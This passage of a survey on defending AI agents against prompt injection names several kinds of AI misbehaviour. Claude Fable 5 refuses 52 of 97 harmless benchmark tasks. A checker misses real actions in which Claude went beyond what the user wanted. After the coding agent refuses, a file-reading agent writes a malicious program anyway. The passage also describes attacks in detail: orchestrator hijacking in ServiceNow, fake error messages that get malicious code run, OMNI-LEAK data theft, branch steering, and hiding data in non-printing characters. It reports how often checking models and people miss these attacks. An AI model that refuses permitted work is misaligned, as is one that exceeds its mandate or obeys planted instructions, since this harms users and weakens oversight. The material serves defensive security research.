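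The researchers tested the shopping assistant on 500 requests, the calendar assistant on 100 pairs of simulated people and the software assistant on 180 real bug reports. No injected instruction succeeded against the protected versions, because the design kept the hostile sentences from crossing the boundary. This does not rule out subtler interference, such as a bug report that directs the repair to the wrong lines.

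### Summaries that weaken the boundary

Several systems from 2026 keep untrusted text away from the model that acts. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) applies the dual LLM design to an assistant that operates a computer through its screen. The privileged model receives a screenshot with every untrusted region blacked out. A quarantined model answers questions about those regions with typed values. The privileged model normally handles these values only as variables, and the software fills them in when it carries out an action.

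*PerMIT* (2026) uses a similar division for stored memories. A quarantined model searches the memory, and the main model receives only a reference to the result. The actual value appears at a confirmation step. This should prevent an attack like ZombieAgent, in which instructions stored in ChatGPT's memory influenced later chats.

Other systems use two models but let free text pass between them. *ORBIT* (2026) describes one such defence as a dual LLM architecture. One model summarises every tool result, and the model with the tools reads the summary. The summarising model has instructions to stick to the facts and treat the text with suspicion, but if the supplier's email manipulates it, it could write in its summary that the user wants the payroll sent. Willison warned against passing on text in this way in his original proposal.

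*WebMCP-Phalanx* (2026) has a quarantined model inspect tool descriptions and clean suspicious results before they reach the privileged model, which has the tools. The paper describes this as "physically preventing the manipulation" of the privileged model's decisions, but the protection depends on the quarantined model removing every hostile instruction. Both defences may make a successful attack less likely, but neither provides the guarantee that comes from withholding free text from the privileged model.

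Passing summaries between models is safer when something other than the models controls the actions. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) proposes one model that reads untrusted material and suggests actions, and a second that can carry them out but sees only labelled summaries or extracted fields. Every action must pass a separate gate. In this design, the gate's rules provide the protection, and dividing the work between models adds to it.

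### Tasks that are hard to divide

As with FIDES, a strict boundary causes problems when the right next step depends on untrusted text. *Twin Agent* (2026) mentions restricting the answers or making a new plan partway through the task as ways around this. If the supplier's email says the delivery address has changed and asks for three different documents, a yes-or-no answer will not provide enough information to write a useful reply.

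The developer can allow more kinds of answer, but has to anticipate what the assistant will need to know. This is easier for a meeting scheduler, which mainly needs times, than for an office assistant that handles any email. The boundary also works only if the assistant has no other way to reach the untrusted text. *L3M* notes that an assistant that opens the untrusted page itself will read the hostile instruction anyway.

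These difficulties help explain why a shared context remains attractive. According to *Confused ChatGPT*, a June 2026 study, third-party apps in ChatGPT share one model context with no partition between them, and isolating each app's context would make some combinations impossible, such as comparing prices from a hotel app and a rewards app. However, IsolateGPT did combine fares from separate apps, though it needed an extra model, more time and more permission prompts.

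## Can tool calls be fixed before untrusted text is read?

The dual LLM design keeps hostile text away from the model that chooses the tools. An application can also make the model commit to its tool calls before it reads any outside text, so that the supplier's email cannot add one. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe several designs based on this idea, which differ in how much freedom they leave the model. All of them follow the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action.

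### Choosing from predefined actions

In an action selector, the model matches the user's request to one of a set of actions that a developer has written in advance, and it never receives the action's results. For example, a shop's chatbot can retrieve a link to the customer's last order or direct the customer to the settings for passwords or payment details. An action can have blanks for the model to fill in, such as a date.

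Suppose the user tells the office assistant to "send today's schedule to my boss", and the developer has already written an action that reads one day's calendar and emails it to the user's manager. The model only selects this action and fills in the date. If a stranger has sent a calendar invitation containing hostile instructions, the boss receives that text with the rest of the schedule, but the model never reads it.

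With an action selector, the developer has to anticipate every kind of request. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that, for an assistant that finds and sorts files, most of the work shifts to writing the commands, and the model largely loses its ability to search by meaning. The centralised pattern was attractive partly because nobody had to write a link between each pair of tools, and the action selector brings that work back.

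### Removing the user's prompt

Context minimisation protects against hostile text in the user's own message. A user may paste text from a website without noticing an instruction in it, or may try to manipulate a company's chatbot. For example, a customer might ask for a quote on a new car and add an instruction to offer a large discount. The model turns the message into a database query for current offers. The application then deletes the message from the context, so the model writes its reply without seeing the instruction.

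Deleting the prompt would do little for the schedule task if the hostile text were in the calendar, because the model would still read the calendar before writing the email. An instruction in the prompt can also remain in text that the model derives from it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a medical chatbot that summarises a patient's symptoms for a doctor and then explains the doctor's diagnosis to the patient. They suggest deleting both the patient's message and the summary before the model writes the explanation, or restricting the summary to a form without free text.

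### Fixing the list of calls

In plan-then-execute, the model can read tool results, but only after it has committed to a list of calls. For the schedule task, the list would be:

1. Call `read_calendar` for today.
2. Call `send_email` with the boss's address and a blank body.

The application makes the first call, and the model uses the result to fill in the body. A hostile invitation cannot add a call to `read_payroll` or replace the boss's address, because the plan already fixes both calls and the recipient. The invitation can still change the body, so the boss might receive an email from a trusted employee containing a false notice that a meeting has been cancelled, or a link to a fake login page.

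A plan is stricter than AgentDojo's filter, which chooses a set of tools for the task. If the task is to email the boss a schedule, the plan allows one email to one address. The filter would leave `send_email` available throughout the session, so a manipulated model could also send the attacker a copy.

Fixing the tool calls first gives less protection when the user's request is open-ended. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a user who asks an assistant to reply to an email with the information the sender wants. If the sender is an attacker, the email could make the assistant search for additional sensitive information and hide it in the reply as non-printing characters, which even a user who checked the draft might miss. Similarly, an assistant whose plan only allows finding and moving files could still move confidential ones to a public network drive.

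Fixing the tool calls in advance prevents untrusted text from changing which actions occur, but the text can still change the data passed to them. Security researchers call the first protection control-flow integrity. It reduces the damage a manipulated session can do, but a single permitted call with the wrong contents can still cause serious harm.

### Writing a program

In code-then-execute, the model writes a program, and ordinary software runs it. For the schedule task, the program could be:

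```
schedule = read_calendar("today")
text = quarantined_model("Format this schedule", schedule)
send_email("john.doe@company.com", text)
```

The model that writes the program never reads the calendar. A quarantined model without tools formats the schedule. Hostile text can still influence that model's output, so the body of the email is no safer than before.

A program can also handle tasks for which a fixed list is too rigid. If a user wants to tell all their regular collaborators about a holiday, nobody knows at the start how many emails the assistant must send. A program can find the collaborators and repeat the same call for each one. This flexibility makes code-then-execute the least restrictive of the four designs.

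### How CaMeL checks the data

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), a 2025 system from Google DeepMind researchers, combines code-then-execute with checks on the data passed to each tool call. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, a planning model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools, while a quarantined model extracts information from untrusted text.

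As in FIDES, every value carries labels, which here record where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that receives the call, its arguments and their labels, and either allows or denies the call.

A company could write a policy for `send_email` with two conditions: the recipient's address must come from the user, and the recipient must be allowed to read everything in the message. In the schedule task, the interpreter would have this information:

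| Value | Where it came from | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Boss's address | User's request | Anyone |
| Today's schedule | Calendar, including the stranger's invitation | User and boss |
| Formatted schedule | The calendar, through the quarantined model | User and boss |

The policy would allow the email. If the user had asked the assistant to send the schedule to whoever organised the afternoon meeting, the address would have come from the calendar, and the policy would deny the call. The same rule would also stop the attack on the dual LLM design in which meeting notes supply a false address for Bob. But, as with ToolFence, knowing where text came from would not reveal a false cancellation in the email to the boss.

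*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) discusses other researchers' finding that the interpreter's tracking can also miss data that influences a value indirectly. Suppose a program sets `urgent` to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if an email mentions a deadline. If the email mentions none, the change never runs, and the interpreter may still treat `urgent` as trusted even though its value depends on the email. A policy that relies on the tracking could then allow a call it should have denied.

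### What CaMeL costs with current models

Peters-Gill and colleagues describe CaMeL's original results on AgentDojo as a large gain in security with a fairly modest loss of usefulness. Later results on usefulness have been less favourable. *AutoDojo* compared ten defences on five models and found that CaMeL was the most effective overall but caused the largest drop in completed tasks on four of the models.

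Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on newer models with MultiAgentDojo, a modified version of AgentDojo. It divides the tools in each environment among two to four specialised agents, and an orchestrator assigns them work. This barely affected difficulty, as undefended models completed 71.0 per cent of tasks on average in AgentDojo and 71.7 per cent in MultiAgentDojo. In the table, each agent runs CaMeL separately. The completion rates are for 97 tasks without an attack, and the attack rates are for 949 cases per model.

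| Model | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Successful attacks, undefended | Successful attacks, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 2.1% | 0.0% |

With CaMeL, the three older models failed roughly half of the tasks they could otherwise complete, and GPT-5.5 failed about 15 per cent of them. Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, possibly because it associated the benchmark with attacks, and this partly explains its low scores. On the other 45 tasks, CaMeL reduced its completion rate from 91.1 to 84.4 per cent.

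Peters-Gill and colleagues conclude that more capable models tend to handle these restrictions better, but the pattern is uneven. On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark for managing industrial equipment, CaMeL reduced GPT-5.5's completion rate from 87.5 to 82.1 per cent. Fable 5's rate fell from 88.4 to 67.0 per cent, a larger drop than that of GPT-4.1, which fell from 81.2 to 64.3 per cent.

CaMeL had no measurable security benefit for GPT-5.5 in this test, because every attack failed without it. The case for using it with such a model depends on attacks the benchmark does not contain. A newly worded attack might deceive the model, but it could not add a call to a program the model had already written.

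The researchers also ran CaMeL without any policies, so the results measure the effect of fixing the program, not of checking the data. With policies on, the interpreter would deny some calls, probably including some that users wanted, which could lower completion rates.

CaMeL also takes more time and computing. Li and colleagues compared it with their own ToolFence on AgentDojo and found it significantly slower than defences that filter text or add instructions to the prompt. This is partly because its programs are usually longer than ordinary tool requests.

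Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues measured how many tokens assistants use when they operate a computer through its screen (*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, 2026). Their version of CaMeL used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended assistant. A version of FIDES used 29.6 times as many, because it ran the planning model again at every step with the full history. These tasks need programs that average 41 tool calls, compared with five in AgentDojo, so the ratios may differ for an office assistant.

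### Successors to CaMeL

Giving every agent its own copy of CaMeL does not protect the agents when they pass work to one another. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, all using GPT-5.2. The user wanted a summary of job applicants sent to a colleague on Slack. An entry in the database contained an instruction to send the applicants' details to an outside email address.

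The database agent and the orchestrator both followed their original programs. The orchestrator's program then inserted the summary, which contained the hostile instruction, into its request to the notification agent. That agent's planning model treats everything in the orchestrator's requests as trusted user input, so it wrote a program with an extra call to `send_email`. Every attack that succeeded against CaMeL in MultiAgentDojo passed from one agent to another in this way.

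Multi-CaMeL splits each request into an instruction and a set of variables. The receiving agent's planning model sees only the instruction, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool result. None of the benchmark's attacks succeeded against multi-CaMeL. GPT-5.5 completed 66.0 per cent of tasks with it, down from 73.2 per cent when each agent ran CaMeL separately. GPT-4.1's rate fell from 38.1 to 24.7 per cent.

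Other systems do some of the checking before the program runs. *CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, a formal way to state rules about the order of events, so that software can verify a plan in advance. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) proposes TACIT, in which the model writes programs in Scala and the compiler checks what each piece of code can access. For example, code that processes classified data cannot print it, save it to a file or send it over a network. TACIT also lets the model define its own functions, which CaMeL's restricted Python does not allow.

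### Which tasks cannot be planned in advance

In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests of CaMeL, most task failures occurred because the model had to write its program before seeing any data. An ordinary assistant can respond to an unexpected result with a new tool call, but CaMeL's interpreter can follow only the paths already in the program. Even the format of a result has to be known in advance, so the researchers added a full description of each tool's output.

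Unexpected results can also go unnoticed. In several AssetOpsBench tasks, an agent could not find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for similar ones. The main program continued as if it had received the right data.

Software engineering often depends on this kind of feedback. To repair a program, a coding assistant might run a test, read the error message, open the file it mentions and find that the fault is in another file, which the assistant could not have named at the start. A plan that allowed it to open any file and run any command would restrict very little.

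Beurer-Kellner and colleagues do not propose either planning design for their coding assistant. In the safest option they consider, a quarantined model converts outside documentation or code into a strictly formatted description of the available functions, for example by limiting names to 30 characters. This keeps hostile sentences out of the coding model's input, but it also removes the explanations and examples that programmers normally rely on.

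Planning ahead also fails when the user leaves the choice of action to outside text. *AutoDojo* calls such tasks "action-open". In one, the user asks the assistant to read an issue Bob raised about some code and try to address it. *AutoDojo* puts 12 of the 60 tasks in its coding, shopping and everyday-assistant environments in this category, including five of the 20 coding tasks. These are benchmark tasks, so the share among real requests could be quite different.

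Office work may be easier to plan. For an assistant that handles email and calendars, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider it "very unlikely" that the choice and order of actions should depend on untrusted data. This judgement applies to typical requests, but not to ones like "do what Alice asks in her email".

A longer program can prepare for more possibilities. Foerster and colleagues had their planning model write branches for what might appear on the screen, such as a cookie notice or a failed click. The programs averaged about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four for AgentDojo tasks, and roughly half of the steps were fallbacks that did not run. They report that their design keeps up to 57 per cent of a frontier model's performance when it is allowed five attempts at each task. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 operating the computer, the system completed 62 of 109 tasks within five attempts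 and 31 on the first.

If a program has branches, attackers can also influence which one it takes. Foerster and colleagues disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice, and the program's ordinary step for dismissing such notices led the assistant to click on it and open the attacker's site. They call this branch steering. The program already included the click, so the attacker did not add an action. Policies are hard to apply to clicks, since a click at a given position might close a notice, delete a file or open a malicious site.

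### Adoption in agent products

In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, a post written for the security company Sophos after April 2026, McKerchar reports that no mainstream agent product had adopted CaMeL or the dual LLM design. He names Claude Code, Cursor, Hermes, GitHub Copilot Agent and Gemini CLI, and adds that no version of CaMeL was ready for production. He does not explain how he checked each product. Sophos sells the kind of security software he recommends in the meantime, such as tools that monitor the computers agents run on.

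The vendors' documentation is consistent with his account but does not settle the question. Anthropic's and OpenAI's guides to tool search describe models that find and call additional tools as a task proceeds, rather than committing to a list at the start. Microsoft has come closer by including FIDES in its Agent Framework, but the framework is a toolkit for developers, and FIDES chooses each call in turn instead of writing a complete program.

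The loss of flexibility probably explains much of this. McKerchar writes that companies' trials of agents have failed when restrictions made the agents ineffective. Also, most of the products he names are mainly for programming, where planning ahead is especially difficult. His list does not cover narrow products such as shop chatbots, for which an action selector takes little work. The simpler designs may therefore be more common than his list suggests.

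## Where does a single point of failure remain?

An application that limits a session's tools, divides the work among models or fixes the plan in advance can still contain one component whose failure undoes the protection. This component is most likely to be a tool that can do almost anything, an orchestrator that passes on any request, a model that runs several of the checks, or the person or software that enforces the rules.

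### A tool that can do almost anything

The developer could replace the office assistant's 12 tools with one, `run_command`, which runs any command on the user's computer. Like `execute-command` in the census of public MCP servers, this tool forms a complete exfiltration chain by itself. It can also reach almost anything the user's account can, so a list of one tool isn't least privilege here. A browser signed in to the user's accounts has a similar reach, because it can open a stranger's page, then the user's mail, then a form that sends data out. Coding assistants can do little without running commands, so their developers can't simply withhold the tool.

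General-purpose tools do not seem to make models easier to deceive. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the results of Gray Swan's three-week competition by setting. Attackers succeeded in 4.82 per cent of attempts against assistants with specialised tools, 3.13 per cent against assistants that operated a screen and 2.51 per cent against coding assistants. Some models did not fit this pattern. For example, attackers succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro 16.2 per cent of the time when it operated a screen and 8.9 per cent when it had specialised tools. But on average, a general-purpose tool seems to raise the L in p × L more than the p.

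#### Sandboxes and separate credentials

After the model has chosen a command, the operating system can still restrict it by running it in a sandbox, which limits the files and network connections it can use. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a sandbox for Claude Code, the company's coding assistant. Commands can change files only in the project's directory. Their network traffic goes through a proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox, which allows connections to approved sites and asks the user about new ones. The same limits apply to any script or program that a command starts, so a manipulated model can't use one to avoid them.

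The two limits depend on each other. Without the network limit, a manipulated session could send out login keys it found on the computer. Without the file limit, it could alter system files to escape the sandbox and regain network access.

The web version of Claude Code also keeps the user's real credentials outside the sandbox. The session holds a restricted credential that works only with a proxy for GitHub. When the session submits code, the proxy checks the request, including whether it goes to the branch the user configured. The proxy adds the real credential only after these checks. In Invariant Labs' demonstration, a credential restricted to one repository would have blocked access to the account's other repositories, even for a session that could run any command.

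Anthropic reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84 per cent in its own use. That figure measures convenience, and the post does not include the number of attacks the sandbox stopped.

#### What a permitted site lets through

Anthropic warns in its documentation that a session with any network access can still leak whatever it can read. A list of permitted sites limits which sites can receive the data, but not which accounts on those sites. If the list includes GitHub, a manipulated session may be able to post private code on a public GitHub page, which is where the data went in Invariant Labs' demonstration. The proxy's check on the branch addresses this for one kind of request to one service, so other services would need their own checks.

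Ordinary mistakes can get through in the same way. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to set up a project by copying a settings file from another project, and later asks it to publish the new project on GitHub. The settings file contains a private key, so publishing the project exposes it. Adam, Lu and colleagues observed this with Claude 4.5 Haiku. A sandbox without network access would have prevented the leak, but it would also have stopped the agent from publishing the project, and they expect users to switch such a sandbox off quickly.

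Adam and colleagues instead propose putting small sandboxes inside each tool. A program analyses the tool's code in advance and lists its effects, such as writing a file or contacting a server. The tool's developer wraps each effect in a sandbox that receives new rules with every call, and the program checks that every effect has a sandbox. The application could then refuse a file-writing tool whose description doesn't mention that it also sends usage statistics to its maker. The approach assumes that somebody has already written suitable rules, and Adam and colleagues have tried it on only one real MCP server.

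#### A second model that checks actions

Claude Code also has an "auto mode", in which a second model reviews potentially harmful actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test by an outside company, Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, using both text tools and a browser. A successful attack would have led to harm such as data theft or fraud.

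| Model and setting | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, auto mode | 0% |
| Latest Claude models, no added checks | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, automatic review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, full access | 19.03% |

Automatic review reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's rate by about 70 per cent. The check had almost nothing to prevent for the Claude models, so their rate of zero is weak evidence about auto mode. Anthropic commissioned the test, and OpenAI has since updated its automatic review. Trajectory Labs tuned the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so the results do not show how auto mode would perform against an attacker who adapted to it.

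### An orchestrator that passes on any request

Dividing tools among several agents limits an attacker's reach only if a manipulated agent cannot get the others to act for it. ServiceNow, whose software many companies use to handle support requests, offers a set of narrow agents called Now Assist. When one agent cannot finish a task, an orchestrator finds another that can.

Aaron Costello of the security firm AppOmni showed how an attacker could use this. He created a user who could submit support tickets but not read other people's. As this user, he submitted a ticket with instructions to copy the text of a confidential ticket into his own, and to find other agents if necessary. An administrator then gave the ticket to an agent that categorised requests. That agent called a second one that could read and update records, and the second agent copied the confidential text into Costello's ticket.

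Both agents ran with the administrator's rights, so the access checks allowed every step, as in any confused deputy attack. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user the administrator role and to email records to an outside address.

Costello reported the behaviour to ServiceNow, which replied that the system was working "as designed", according to AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World*. The company updated its documentation and emailed customers about the risk, but in early 2026 the feature was still on by default. Costello largely agreed that the system was working as designed. The Hacker News (2025) quotes him calling the discovery alarming "because it isn't a bug in the AI".

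ServiceNow is right that customers can change the settings, but AppOmni found that agents on the same channel join the same team and become available to one another by default, often without users realising it. A customer who has given each agent only a few tools may therefore have created a team that can use all of those tools. Costello recommends putting agents for separate tasks in separate teams, which would limit an attacker to one team's tools, and requiring a person's approval before an agent changes records or sends email. AppOmni sells software that monitors these agents, but both recommendations work without it.

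#### Fake error messages

*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) describes attacks on AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, three frameworks for building groups of agents. In the simplest attack, the attacker puts a fake error message in a file, claiming that the file must be run as a program before anyone can view it. When a user asks for the file's contents, the agent that reads files opens it and reports the error to the orchestrator, which asks another agent to run the file. The program then gives the attacker control of the computer.

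The agent that read the hostile text could not run programs, and the agent that ran the program received what looked like a normal request. The orchestrator connected them because it is supposed to respond to errors by trying something else.

Attacks that began on a web page succeeded 45 to 64 per cent of the time on average, depending on the orchestrator. These averages are only approximate, since the paper gives one orchestrator an average of 58 per cent even though its lowest rate for any single model was 60 per cent. GPT-4o never ran the malicious program when the user asked for it directly, but groups of agents using GPT-4o ran it in 58 to 90 per cent of these attacks.

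Triedman and colleagues distinguish this attack from prompt injection, partly because three known injection texts almost never worked on the same systems. But the attack also places instructions in untrusted text, in this case a fake error message, so it may be better to see it as a more effective form of prompt injection. The models date from 2024, and current ones would probably detect such a crude message more often.

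In one run, the coding agent refused to write a malicious program. The file-reading agent then wrote one, with a comment warning against running it, and a third agent ran it. A refusal by one agent therefore protects the user only if the orchestrator does not try to finish the task another way.

#### OMNI-LEAK

*OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) tested an orchestrator that controlled a database agent and an email agent. The database had a public table of employees and a private table of their social security numbers. The database agent could open the private table only when working for a user with permission.

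The attacker had no such permission but could write to the public table. The hostile entry took effect when a user with permission asked an ordinary question, such as which department somebody worked in. The database agent read the entry, retrieved the numbers and added an instruction to its answer to email them to the attacker. The orchestrator passed this instruction on to the email agent. Access control worked correctly at every step, because the user had permission to see the numbers.

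The table shows the average number of questions needed for one successful theft when the attacker did not know how the database was organised. The ranges cover three database sizes, with 500 runs for each.

| Model used for every agent | Questions per successful theft |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 7 to 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14 to 20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 34 to 56 |
| o4-mini | No thefts in 1,500 runs |
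| Claude Sonnet 4 | No thefts in 1,500 runs |

Claude Sonnet 4's result depended on how the attack tried to extract the data. In a version without an email agent, the hostile entry contained an instruction to copy the numbers into the public table. Sonnet 4 did this between about once in 78 questions and once in 500, depending on the database. Naik and colleagues suggest that the model's training may have made it wary specifically of suspicious email addresses.

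The researchers also combined the most and least resistant models. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the orchestrator and GPT-4.1 mini in the other roles, a theft took 6 to 16 questions. GPT-4.1 mini reworded the hostile instruction in its answer, so the orchestrator received nothing obviously suspicious. With the roles reversed, a theft took at least 84 questions, and none succeeded in four of the six test conditions. A developer who uses the most resistant model only for the orchestrator would therefore gain little protection from this attack.

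#### Checking what agents pass to one another

The best defense against these attacks is to restrict what passes between agents. IsolateGPT's hub asks the user for permission before one app can use another, and multi-CaMeL stops one agent from sending another an instruction that depends on a tool result. In Costello's test, a rule like multi-CaMeL's would have prevented the ticket from bringing in the record-keeping agent.

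Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a less strict measure. When Claude Code's main agent delegates a task to a subagent, its instruction takes the place of the user's message inside the subagent, so any task looks as if the user had authorised it. The checking model therefore compares each task with the user's own words before the main agent hands it over, and can block it. When the subagent finishes, the checking model reviews everything the subagent did, but can only add a warning to the results. The main agent still reads those results and could ignore the warning.

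### Several checks that run on the same model

An application can require a second model to approve each tool call. Suppose each model misses 1 per cent of attacks. If their failures are independent, both miss an attack with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01 per cent. If they always fail on the same attacks, both miss 1 per cent, and the second model adds nothing. In general, when each model fails with probability p and their failures have correlation ρ, the probability that both fail is

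p² + ρp(1 − p).

| Correlation between failures | Both models miss the attack |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 0.11% |
| 0.5 | 0.5% |
| 1 (always fail together) | 1% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 makes a joint failure about 11 times as likely as it would be with independent models.

#### How often attacks transfer

Dziemian and colleagues reran up to 2,679 of their competition's successful attacks on every model. How often an attack succeeded depended strongly on which model it had originally beaten. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded 44 to 81 per cent of the time against each of the others. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, never succeeded against Opus 4.5 and succeeded only 1 per cent of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5.

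If a model is about as hard to deceive when it checks actions as when it performs them, Opus 4.5 would be a good check on Qwen3 VL, but a weaker model checking Opus 4.5 would miss roughly half or more of the attacks that deceive Opus 4.5. But the researchers did not test the models as checkers, and 44 attacks are a small sample. Participants could also adapt an attack that had worked on one model to another, which may have raised the transfer rates.

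A second copy of the same model might catch some attacks that fool the first, because a model's output varies between runs. For the Claude and GPT models, an attack that had worked once worked again on the same model at least half the time. Even if the copy catches an attack, an attacker who can send another email can try again.

Using models from different developers should help somewhat. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which reports on an earlier competition, found that models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. But some attacks work across developers. One template presented the conversation as a simulation with a control panel. With small changes, it worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios used by Dziemian and colleagues.

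#### Shared mistakes without an attacker

Models also tend to make the same honest mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of models often chose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models agreed more. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared 568 forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini and found an average correlation of 0.77 between two models' errors. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

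Taking a vote may therefore not help. For 98.4 per cent of the questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models gave the right answer. A majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. These tests contained no hostile text, so they can't be used to estimate ρ for attacks. But they suggest that if the office assistant picks the wrong Anna, a second model might well pick her too.

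*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025) calls the problem "monoculture collapse" when it affects a group of agents built on similar models. It warns that testing each agent separately will not show that the group is safe.

#### Giving the checker different information

Keeping the hostile text away from the second model also reduces correlation. In auto mode, the checking model receives the user's messages and the requested tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's explanations. If the office assistant worked this way, the checker would receive the user's request for a delivery schedule and the assistant's requested call to email the payroll. It could block the call without reading the supplier's message. Hostile text could still reach the checker if the assistant copied that text into a tool call.

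In Anthropic's tests, an earlier version of the checker wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 5.7 per cent of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, and 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few real actions, the true miss rate for them could be from about 8 to 30 per cent.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change does not clearly permit overwriting its history. Keeping tool results from the checker cannot prevent such errors, because the agent and the checker rely on the same ambiguous request.

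### People who approve too much

Meta's Rule of Two, IsolateGPT and Progent all rely on a person to approve some actions. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. Most of those requests are probably safe, so the figure alone does not show that users are careless.

An experiment by Anthropic provides stronger evidence. A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers for what they were told was a coding study. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The checking model blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent). The table combines the two sets of decisions, and its remaining cells are calculated from the published counts.

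| | Checking model blocked | Checking model allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the person and the checking model would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the checking model stopped alone. Human approval added little because most testers approved almost anything, not because they made the same mistakes as the model.

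Testers also became less careful over time. They refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Because of this approval fatigue, adding more prompts can make each one less useful.

The testers were not working on their own projects and knew that nothing of theirs was at risk, so they may have been less careful than real users. Anthropic also published the results to support making auto mode the default. But real users may not be careful either, since a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips all permission prompts.

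People seem to pay more attention when the decision is more meaningful. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of its proposed plans, compared with 3 per cent of individual actions. Some of those rejections must be about quality rather than safety. Even so, asking the office assistant's user to approve one plan to "send the delivery schedule to the supplier" may work better than asking about every file the assistant opens.

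Auto mode replaces many of these human decisions with a model's. Anthropic made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026, and in October it announced that most Claude apps would follow. If the checker keeps failing to approve an action, the software stops and asks the user. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

### Software that enforces the rules

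Every limit on a session's reach depends on ordinary software, such as the program that compares a tool call with a list or the proxy that checks a web address. A flaw in that software could let a manipulated session do what the rules forbid. For example, two programs might interpret the same address differently.

Correct software can also enforce the wrong settings. ServiceNow has an option, off by default, that makes all of an agent's tools run without supervision if any one of them does. An administrator who turns it on could cancel approvals for many tools with one change. The rules may also depend on false information, as when hostile text was used to forge an authorisation in the tests of Risk-Aware Causal Gating.

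Even so, a developer can test a small program more thoroughly than a model. Suppose a rule for the office assistant depends only on which of the 12 tools the model requests, whether the session has read untrusted text and whether it has read private data. A developer can test all 48 possible cases (12 × 2 × 2), but nobody can test a model on every email a supplier might write.

A program's failures are less random than a model's. Once a developer has corrected a mistake, the same input will not cause it again, but until then an attacker who knows about the mistake can exploit it every time, in every company that uses the software. In many designs the attacker would also have to manipulate the model first, so a model that resists manipulation still provides useful protection. It provides none if the attacker can reach the faulty software directly, as with the fake clicks in Claude for Chrome.

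These advantages also shrink as the program grows. A complete sandbox depends on the operating system, the proxy and the rules for each permitted service, which are far harder to test than 48 cases. Adam and colleagues analyse tools without a model to make the results predictable, but their system still needs correct descriptions of the libraries that tools use, and proof that a remote server is running the code the program analysed.

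Some decisions also require understanding language, such as whether a sentence in the reply to the supplier reveals a price the company meant to keep private. The developer would have to leave that decision to a model or a person, or restrict the reply to a fixed form.
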